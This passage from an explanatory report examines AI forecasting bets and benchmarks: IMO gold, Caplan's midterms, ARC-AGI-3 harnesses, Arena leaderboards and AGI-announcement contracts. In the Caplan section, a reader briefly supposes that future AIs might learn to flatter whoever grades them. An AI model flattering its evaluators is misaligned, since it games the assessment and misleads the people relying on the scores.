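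Some of the terms covered very unlikely cases, such as a company that reported how long its system spent on some problems but not on others. Christiano said three times that he doubted such things would come up. Yudkowsky never commented on the terms, so Christiano effectively wrote them alone, but they don't look slanted. Christiano was strict about timing but generous about marking, and he said it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory if an AI solved the 2025 paper later that year.

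### July 2025

Three days before the contest, Manifold's price was 45%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects the announcements and reactions. OpenAI's announcement came first, on July 19. An experimental language model had worked through the exam in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and agreed on a score. The total was 35 out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and no solution to the sixth.

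Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators marked the system's proofs by the criteria they use for students. The system worked in ordinary language and within the time limit.

The official marking was valuable because the cutoff for gold was exactly 35, so a contestant with that score would have lost the medal by dropping a single mark. OpenAI's proofs were correct as far as anyone could tell, but some readers found their odd, garbled style impenetrable. A discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that coordinators can mark a clean, standard proof quickly but have to work through a messy one to decide whether it is valid. Without Google's officially marked result, Christiano might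 have had to guess what a jury would do with OpenAI's proofs.

Yudkowsky's side won under the bet's written terms. Manifold's price had already jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, although one reader of Christiano's post thought the result didn't count yet. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the bet as a hit for Yudkowsky and cites both companies' scores.

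Mowshowitz thought the outcome was less clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved Problem 6. That is a fair point about how much Christiano got wrong, but it doesn't change who won, because his correct prediction about the hardest problem was a separate one.

The table shows what became of the clauses.

| Clause | What people argued about beforehand | What happened in July 2025 |
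|---|---|---|
| Finished before the contest | Whether a newer model could take the 2024 paper | Both companies announced their results within five days of the second exam |
| Four and a half hours a day | Whether a slower system should count | Both companies said they had kept to the limit |
| Formal or ordinary language | How much help a system gets when people translate the problems for it | Both systems used ordinary language, so nobody needed the rules on translation |
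| Company may mark its own work | What to do with a proof unlike any student's | Google's official marks made the question unimportant |
| No open-source requirement | Whether a private system should count | Neither company had released its model, so the requirement would have ruled out both |

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems, enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages. If the systems had solved a fifth problem, the time limit would have been the main obstacle to a yes resolution.

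Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* disagreed about whether an older model should count if people worked out how to prompt it after seeing the problems. Christiano's terms also prevented this argument by requiring the developer to finalize the software and settings beforehand.

### What the official markers didn't check

The coordinators confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but they didn't validate the system or how Google had used it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the IMO president cautioned that the contest couldn't check the methods, the amount of computing or whether people had helped. Christiano therefore had to rely on the companies for the rest of the criterion, including the time limit and the date each system was finished.

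The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated why such conditions matter by imagining a team leader who gives students several days per problem, rewrites the questions for them, lets them work together, submits only their best solutions, or quietly withdraws the team if it does badly. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could then reliably win gold. Tao refused to comment on any AI result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest.

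Christiano's terms already dealt with some of this. They fixed the time, barred any rewording that would help a human contestant, and stopped a company from picking its best attempt afterwards. They didn't limit computing power, and Mowshowitz was 80% confident that OpenAI's run had cost over $1 million. They also didn't mention advice in the prompt. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to past problems and some general tips, which seems fair, since students spend years on that kind of preparation. A hint about a particular problem would be different, and one participant in the coordinator discussion would have called it cheating if the number 6 had appeared anywhere in the prompt for Problem 4.

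### The same medal with different fine print

Two real-money platforms offered contracts with almost the same headline as Manifold's market. Under Polymarket's rules, reproduced by the market data site Struct, the contract would resolve to yes if any AI won IMO gold by the end of 2025. But the rules named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a prize competition, as the sources for settling it. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows about $1 million of trading, with "No" at 99.9 cents in the latest trades. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee, together with XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the prize.

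The traders were probably right to expect a no, because Google and OpenAI hadn't won either of those competitions. Before the contest, one commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* pointed out that real-money markets gave about 30% while Manifold gave 70%, and another suggested that the real-money contracts required an open-source system. Metaculus did put this condition in the title of its question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021).

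These markets had similar headlines but different questions. An exam run by outsiders makes the score hard to dispute, but the bettors still have to specify whose announcement counts and which systems may enter.

### Bryan Caplan's midterms

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm. It got 31 out of 100, a D. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts were exaggerating. Matthew Barnett, who later saw the D as remarkable progress, challenged him to a bet. Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

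In *AI Bet!*, Caplan agrees to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A- on at least five of them, and loses $500 otherwise. Barnett paid his stake in January 2023.

Caplan marks the papers in his own bet, which is an obvious problem. He has to use the same scale as for his students, and Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept. Tabarrok is Caplan's friend but isn't an obvious ally in this dispute, because he had told Caplan that AI could already beat most of their students. Tabarrok can't change a mark. He can only replace an exam that was flawed or unfairly marked with the next most recent midterm. If he excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

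These rules protect Barnett reasonably well against a hostile marker, but they have gaps. Each replacement exam is older than the last, so it is more likely to be in a model's training data. The terms also leave open who writes the AI's instructions and whether it may search the web. If either man dies or can't comply, Caplan's heirs keep the $500, even if the AI would have passed.

The bet looked lopsided within three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports that he gave GPT-4 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A. He had expected a C that year and perhaps a B in three years. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam was in the model's training data, but friends told him it wasn't. He then gave GPT-4 the midterm for a completely new course, and it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New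 Midterm and Gets an A*.

Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had also given GPT-4 the first exam and awarded it 66. His mark was lower than Caplan's, although he stood to gain from a high one. The two scores aren't a clean comparison of the markers, because GPT-4 wrote different answers each time and gave opposite verdicts on one true-or-false question. But its two answers about the minimum wage made much the same points, and Caplan gave 17 out of 20 where Barnett gave 8, a gap that could easily change a grade.

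Readers complained instead about Caplan's marking. He took marks off an answer about universal basic income partly because it missed "the real point" of running an experiment, which in his view is to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. One reader said this penalised the model for its politics. Another wondered whether future AIs would learn to flatter the person marking them. Students do this too, and the bet requires only that Caplan treat the AI as he would a student.

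Caplan didn't concede after GPT-4's first A because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. His estimate was sensible, and it implies that the AI has about an 88–91% chance of an A on each exam, if that chance is the same for every exam and the results are independent. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got A-range grades on seven of eight law exams and a B+ on the other. At that rate, an AI would win the bet for Barnett about 83% of the time. Law exams are only a rough guide to Caplan's, but they show how odd results can still occur. An earlier model did worst in administrative law because the Supreme Court had overturned a central precedent after the model's training data ended.

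The bet is still open. In July 2025, a market listed on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance.

### What a medal means for a machine

Exams are useful for people because abilities tend to go together. A teenager who wins IMO gold, for example, will probably be good at much other mathematics. Christiano realised early on that this might not hold for machines. He wrote that solving the hardest problems goes along with winning gold among humans, but that the link looked noisy for machines.

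A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest said that existing programs could probably solve most olympiad geometry problems by brute algebra once someone had translated them. In 2015, the easiest five problems included two geometry problems, an equation problem and a functional equation, and the last two also suited specialised software. A program built for such problems might have scored 35 points that year without being able to attempt the hardest one. That score would have met the bet's conditions, even though the program would not have been much good at mathematics in general.

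Language models won the medal, and OpenAI said that its model wasn't built specially for the contest. Many observers found this more impressive than the score. But the bet would have settled the same way if a bundle of specialised solvers had won, so its result doesn't show whether the winner was built for the contest.

Others doubted that the score showed much. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that he arrived at university with an IMO gold medal and was no help to researchers. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, argued that the skills the contest tests are far from the most important ones in original research. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributed the uninformative result to bad luck. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was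 much harder than anything a system had solved, so the exam had little chance of revealing anything new.

Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Litt, who pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt said the remaining obstacles, such as long-term planning, might be overcome soon, but warned against reading too much into recent progress. He has since conceded his bet about AI-written research papers, but he couldn't have predicted the timing from the medal alone.

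The contest soon became too easy to separate the best systems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved the same. This didn't affect the bet, which had a 2025 deadline, but a rule that still relied on IMO gold would now be obsolete.

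### Evidence about speed

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet to find out whose picture of AI progress was more accurate, and Caplan and Barnett bet to find out whether AI would improve as fast as its admirers said. Neither bet was meant to define AGI, so each needed only an exam that was hard for the AI systems of the time and a deadline for passing it.

Christiano wrote down in advance how the result would change his forecasts. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as industrialisation did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt jump to very powerful AI from 30% to 50%. He planned a smaller change if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, as happened. These commitments make the result informative even for people who think olympiad problems are a poor measure of intelligence.

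Forecasts for the same event show how wrong people were about the pace of AI progress, more clearly than forecasts for a vaguer milestone could have. According to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024.

One bet is still weak evidence about who forecasts well. Christiano first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week just by looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. He later said that this part of his mistake came from misjudging the contest's difficulty and had little to do with AI. He would have preferred more bets.

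The bet changed Caplan's mind more quickly, almost six years before its deadline. He had relied on the base rate of overhyped technologies, which he put at 95% or more, but after GPT-4 got its first A he wrote that base rates had "clearly failed me". He and Barnett have since made a separate bet about the larger question, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Caplan will have to pay if the world's real output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any single year before 2043.

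## Fixing the conditions of a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. Bettors turn it into a criterion by adding a threshold and a deadline, such as "85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026". Even with an exact threshold, two people can run the same model on the same tasks and honestly report very different scores, because whoever runs a benchmark can usually choose the software around the model, the tools it may use and how much computing to pay for. Less is left open in the Mathematical Olympiad, where the organisers decide how long contestants get, what they may bring and who marks their work.

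### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, consists of small puzzles on a coloured grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built them to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they don't advance while the player thinks. Montezuma's Revenge didn't either when Astra played it.

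ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results from September 2026 in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. After each move, the model loses its reasoning and keeps only the notes it chose to save. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed for long conversations. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

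The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
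| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Someone who had bet on a score of 85% would lose at every reasoning setting with the standard harness and win at every setting with the adapter. Naming ARC Prize as the source wouldn't settle the bet, because it publishes both scores. With a threshold of 50%, the reasoning setting would matter too, since Astra passes with the standard harness only at the three highest settings.

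The previous spring's rules support a decent argument for the "no" side. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the foundation announced that its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Models would get a five-sentence prompt and no tools, and would keep their own replies from one turn to the next, much as they keep notes in the standard harness now. Anyone who bet on an "official" score at that time could reasonably expect those conditions.

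The "yes" side can reply that the foundation meant the rule to exclude software built specially for these games. In the foundation's own tests, one such harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The adapter relies on general features instead, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. So 99.9% is probably the better measure of what Astra can do, while 62.7% is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models. The bet should have specified which score would count, so that neither side had to argue about it after the result.

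Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. The Hacker News commenter intenex complained that OpenAI's launch figures compared Astra's adapter score with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although a note estimated that Sol would score about 30% in the same harness.

### What the percentage measures

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which levels it finishes and how many actions it takes, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that it solved 85% of the games. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI needs *a* actions, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a maximum of 1. It scores 0 for a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The final score is the average over all the games.

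Squaring makes the scoring harsh. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit, but it isn't penalized for thinking. A system would score 85% if it finished every level with about 8.5% more actions than the baseline, or if it played perfectly in 85% of the games and scored zero in the others. A system that failed only the last level of every five-level game couldn't score more than 67%.

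The result therefore depends on which humans set the baseline. ARC Prize's paper defines the baseline as the second-best result among the testers in one part and as the upper median in another. The report on Astra uses the median among players who completed the level. If the second-best tester finished a level in 24 actions and the median player in 40, an AI that took 40 actions would get 100% against the median but only 36% against the second-best tester.

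The claim that "humans can solve 100%" also depends on how the foundation chose the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished, so up to eight could have failed. The median excludes everyone who never completed the level. Astra beat this baseline on nearly every level, but a bettor who wrote "better than the average person" would still have to say whether the average includes people who didn't finish.

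### Conditions that change the result

ARC Prize's benchmarks supply examples of most of the conditions a bettor needs to fix.

| Condition | How it can change the outcome |
|---|---|
| Version | The best competition entry scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and the best in 2025 scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |
| Question set | A program that replays human moves gets 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 |
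| Harness | Astra's score at the highest reasoning setting rises by 36 points in the adapter |
| Tools | With a place to run code, Astra wrote maze solvers and planners, which the human testers didn't have |
| Attempts | ARC Prize uses a single run, whereas a company could pick the best of several |
| Budget | Every Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000 |
| Tester | A developer can choose which of its own results to publish |
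| Contamination | A developer can train a model on lookalike tasks without ever seeing a hidden one |

The budget is easy to leave out of a bet's conditions because it doesn't affect the model's knowledge. But ARC Prize caps each evaluation run at $10,000 in its testing policy, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limit the leaderboard to systems that cost less than that. All twelve Astra runs exceeded the limit. A bet on a score "under ARC Prize's published rules" might therefore resolve to no in both harnesses, even though ARC Prize ran the tests itself and celebrated the results.

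The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If the milestone is AI that can replace people cheaply, Astra fell far short of it on these games. The cost is irrelevant to someone interested only in whether a machine can learn this efficiently from experience.

Bettors also disagree about who should run a test. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market about a set of very hard mathematics problems, one trader couldn't see why anyone would take AI companies' internal numbers seriously. Another thought OpenAI hadn't invented its 32% score and that the score should count. They also argued about the same model running with vastly more computing power. The results with and without the extra computing power could both be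 genuine, so trusting the company wouldn't settle which one should count.

### The same threshold for a prize

The foundation also runs a competition, in which 85% has been the threshold for a grand prize. Its conditions are much stricter than those for testing commercial models. Entrants must publish their solutions as open source, and the ARC-AGI-2 contest allows about $0.42 of computing per task. OpenAI couldn't win with Astra unless it released the model and found a far cheaper way to run it. A model could therefore reach 85% on the leaderboard without winning the prize.

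Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* shows how a prize's rules can also make a "yes" easier. Its main criterion is a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. But under a clause about future changes, the deciding condition is that the grand prize has been paid or that there is a binding commitment to pay it.

Since 2026 is the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the foundation has guaranteed the grand prize to the best team, so the Manifold market could resolve to yes without anyone reaching 85%. One trader put the chance of a yes at 12% and bet on no because the best affordable open-source system was 61 points short. The trader reasoned sensibly about the technology but overlooked the guarantee. The market stood at 45% with about eight months left. Its creator would have to decide whether the clause meant to cover changes to the threshold overrides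 the score. The more natural reading is that it does, given that purpose.

### Hidden questions can still leak

To limit contamination, ARC Prize keeps two sets of 55 ARC-AGI-3 games out of public view. It uses the fully private set for its competition and the semi-private set for commercial models. The second set is only semi-private because testing a company's model means sending the games to the company's computers. ARC Prize requires agreements not to retain the data, and it replaces the benchmark roughly every year.

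Even when the test tasks are secret, a developer can have a model invent tasks like the public ones, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of these, little in the hidden tasks may be new to the model. The foundation believes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were contaminated this way, perhaps unintentionally. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's scheme for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt contained neither the scheme nor the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised the score.

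The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3's hidden games to differ from the public ones, and it monitors the gap between public and hidden scores for signs of leakage. Outsiders would struggle to interpret that gap because the paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

Bettors could exclude contaminated results, but they would then have to decide who must prove whether a result is clean. If the developer must prove it, the question may never resolve yes, as with the old Metaculus clause about SAT papers, while almost any result will count if the other side must prove contamination. Using new questions, as the Olympiad does, avoids most of this dispute.

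### Betting on which model people like

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed list of questions. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores in much the same way as chess ratings. The ranking is public and changes often, which makes it convenient for prediction markets. In 2026, a contract that used the ranking drew about $5 million of trading from 7,380 people, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June*.

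Under the contract, the winner is the company with the highest-ranked model at noon, Eastern Time, on June 30. Ties in rank are broken by score, and then by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. These rules leave no need to debate what "best" means, but the ranking depends on voters choosing the answer they prefer. That might be the one that is friendlier or has tidier headings, and few voters check whether a difficult answer is correct.

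In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on Arena's leaderboard and took second place. The version Meta released to the public later came in around 32nd. A contract on whether Meta would reach the top three would have paid out on a model that people couldn't download. Arena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

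Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the launch. Companies could withhold weak results and publish a strong one. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, some would score higher by luck. If random error typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice a company also learns which style voters like, and that part of the advantage doesn't disappear as more votes come in.

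Private testing is a normal part of Arena's business. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and argues that Arena has to stay neutral because its customers pay for a ranking that people trust. That gives Arena a real incentive to be neutral, but it doesn't remove the effect of choosing among many results.

The timing of a contract can make the noise matter more. In August 2026, Orrery's *Will OpenAI's Astra model debut on the Arena Leaderboard* (2026) reproduced a Polymarket contract on whether Astra would score at least 1500. The contract would use the score at noon on the day after the model first appeared, when a new model may have relatively few votes. It excluded provisional scores labeled "AutoEval".

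In 2025, Arena also changed its default ranking to one with "style control", a statistical adjustment for answer length and formatting. It developed the adjustment because voters tend to favour long answers with a lot of formatting. The June contract and the Astra contract specify style control off, while the contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* uses the default, with style control on. Two people could therefore bet under different contracts on the same company having the best model on the same day, and only one of them might win.

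### Forecasts that went out of date

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on several benchmarks. The best known are MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The forecasters had to predict the best published score on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH in August 2021 was 6.9%.

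Forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. The score on a video recognition benchmark was also slightly above the forecast, but the score on a test of whether image recognition systems can resist deliberate tampering was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

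Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had waited until July 1, the forecasters would have looked much better on the official record, although the model would have been just as capable. When a benchmark is checked only once a year, the timing of one announcement can decide the result.

The website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, and the pay averaged about $20 per question, which may partly explain their errors. But Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group around $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 score had already reached the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt had thought the original forecasts predicted surprisingly fast progress.

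By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both were well within the ranges Steinhardt had forecast in July 2022, and the Metaculus community's forecasts were slightly better than his. So people could learn to forecast these benchmarks after one bad surprise, though by then the benchmarks had less room to measure further progress.

A dispute about calculators shows why the harness mattered even for a written test. Weeks after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Many contest problems become much easier if a program can try a thousand possible answers. The people who measured human performance on MATH didn't allow calculators, but the text of Steinhardt's Metaculus question had no such restriction. For a related question, someone had added the restriction in a comment, where a forecaster could easily miss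 it.

The related question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025. The best score on MATH had taken about three and a half years to rise from 6.9% to nearly full marks. Progress was much faster on ARC-AGI-3, where the best model scored 0.37% when the benchmark launched in March 2026 and Astra nearly completed it in September. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had expected it to last about a year, according to posts that Hacker News commenters quoted.

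### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and his fellow researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AGI might be only a few years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

- More than 80% on every subject in MMLU
- More than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- More than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, the programming benchmark, with one attempt at each
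- Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, on Christiano's terms
- A single training run that used over 10³⁰ calculations or about $1 billion of computing
- The dishwashing robot described earlier
- The limit on Tesla's driving mistakes, also described earlier

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. Tomás B. took the January 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the January 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even.

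The terms for 2026 were riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than they may look. If the seven milestones were independent and equally likely, each would need only about a 23% chance for two or more to happen half the time. Better language models helped with several milestones at once, so they weren't independent, but the calculation shows that betting against a list of events can be risky even when each one is unlikely.

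Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both did so before the other side had clearly won under the rules. Some readers thought GPT-4 had passed the MMLU milestone with its average of 86.4%, but Barnett pointed out that the bet required over 80% on every subject, and OpenAI hadn't published scores for each subject. He had written on Manifold that he would probably lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on these benchmarks.

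Later results support the concessions. The MATH score passed 90% before 2025, and AI systems won Olympiad gold in July 2025, so two milestones were met before the first deadline. A strict opponent could still have invoked the bet's clause on cheating, which excluded any result if "some of the test examples" were in the training data. Few developers could rule that out for old problems available online.

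Barnett later admitted that he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a hard dataset and had downloaded it only after the score jumped. He estimated that about 80% of its problems needed little more than putting numbers into a formula. He also realised that random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, that incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS, and that spending on training was already growing fast enough to reach the $1 billion threshold. He still thought they had been right about the condition involving dishes.

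Barnett's median date for an AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. The size of the second change suggests that he took the loss seriously and wasn't just making excuses for having underestimated AI. When a commenter told him to shorten his timelines more, he didn't really agree, but said the answer might depend on what people meant by AGI. He had never thought that passing the benchmarks would amount to AGI. He chose them because people with different theories of how AGI would arrive could all expect AI to do well on them first.

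### When Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well when people make it a target. A test score can be a good guide to the ability of systems that nobody prepared for the test. Once developers are rewarded for the score, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not make their systems much more capable. Meta's conversational model and the specially built ARC harness both fit this description. One commenter, replying to intenex, called AI benchmarking "exhibit A" for the law.

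The bets probably had little to do with this, since no company would retrain a model to help Tomás B. win $500. The pressure comes from customers, investors and rivals who read the same scores, so even a small private bet can have the same problem if it relies on a famous benchmark. An obscure benchmark is less exposed to that pressure, but it is also more likely that nobody will run it.

Turning a test into a target does less damage when the easiest way to pass is to acquire the ability it measures. Developers trained their models on huge amounts of mathematics, which must have helped them on MATH, but the models also went on to solve new Olympiad problems, which suggests that they had gained real mathematical ability. Fresh questions can also show how much of an old score came from memorisation. In the discussion of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, a commenter described a new set of school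 arithmetic problems that the company Scale had matched to an older set. GPT and Claude models did nearly as well on the new problems as on the old ones, while some other companies' models did noticeably worse.

Goodhart's law also can't explain every obsolete benchmark, because some tests are just too easy. Good systems will reach the top of such a test even if their developers behave honestly, and it will then be useless for telling them apart. Barnett's account of MATH mostly describes this problem.

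Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 may involve some of both. The hidden games and the low number of actions make simple memorisation unlikely, but outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI trained the model on similar games. ARC Prize calls the result a step change in what frontier models can do, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize warned at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Someone who bet on "AGI, as shown by 85% on ARC-AGI-3" would be using a definition that the benchmark's designers reject.

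## Settling by announcement, judge or vote

Exams and benchmarks need someone to run them under agreed conditions. A question writer can avoid that work by asking when a particular company or person will say that AGI has arrived. This criterion is easy to check, but it depends on what the speaker chooses to say, and they may have reasons to announce AGI early or to keep quiet.

### What the announcement contracts pay for

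Polymarket's contract on OpenAI is the plainest example of settling by announcement. Under the rules reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), the answer is yes if OpenAI or "an official representative" "announces" by the end of 2026 that the company has built AGI. The primary source is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. Struct records that 1,000 people traded $358,000 in an earlier contract with the same wording but a 2025 deadline. In the latest trades, a "Yes" share in that contract sold for a tenth of a cent.

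Kalshi headlines its version "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" The official name, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", is more accurate. It appears in CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a record kept by the US derivatives regulator. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the bet depends on whether OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", and OpenAI is the only source used to settle it.

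Kalshi also has a contract on whether any company will announce AGI, and its rules are much stricter about wording. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives them in full. The company must say explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. The company itself needs only a verifiable identity and coverage by at least two of the listed news sources, so a start-up that two of them had profiled could settle the contract with a press release.

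None of these contracts defines AGI, so a company can use whatever definition it likes, including a new one of its own. Traders therefore don't have to argue about harnesses or contaminated training data. But a company could easily cause a false yes by declaring AGI to sell a new product, or a false no by building AGI and staying silent to avoid regulation or public alarm.

The prices suggest that traders understand this. In one set of Kalshi prices, the chance of an OpenAI announcement was 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If OpenAI hasn't announced AGI by the start of 2027, these figures imply a 13% chance that it will do so that year (11 points out of the remaining 85), and about the same chance for each of the next two years. We would expect a roughly steady yearly chance if the announcement depended mostly on the company's mood and marketing. If traders thought it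 depended on an approaching technical threshold, the yearly chance should probably rise. This reading is rough because few people want to lock up money until 2030, which distorts long-dated prices.

The "any company" contract stood at 71% for an announcement before 2030. Some of the gap between that and OpenAI's 44% must come from OpenAI's rivals, and some may come from firms not seen as rivals. The two sets of prices may also be from different days.

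In late 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. On June 3, 2026, Polymarket's price was 12%. If the chance had been spread evenly over the year, 12% in January would have fallen to about 7% by then, so traders may have come to think an announcement slightly more likely. But only $78,000 had been traded in total, so traders may not have been paying the market much attention.

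### "I think we're there"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters and came very close to making the announcement these contracts describe.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He told Fortune (2026) that calling Astra the first AGI would be "reasonable", and that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he once predicted.

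Brockman is certainly an official representative of OpenAI, and he was speaking at an official briefing, but his remarks may not count as announcing that OpenAI had created AGI. He gave a personal opinion and invited people to disagree with it. Siegler, citing The New Stack's report in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, writes that when someone asked Brockman directly whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he didn't say yes. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, meaning OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

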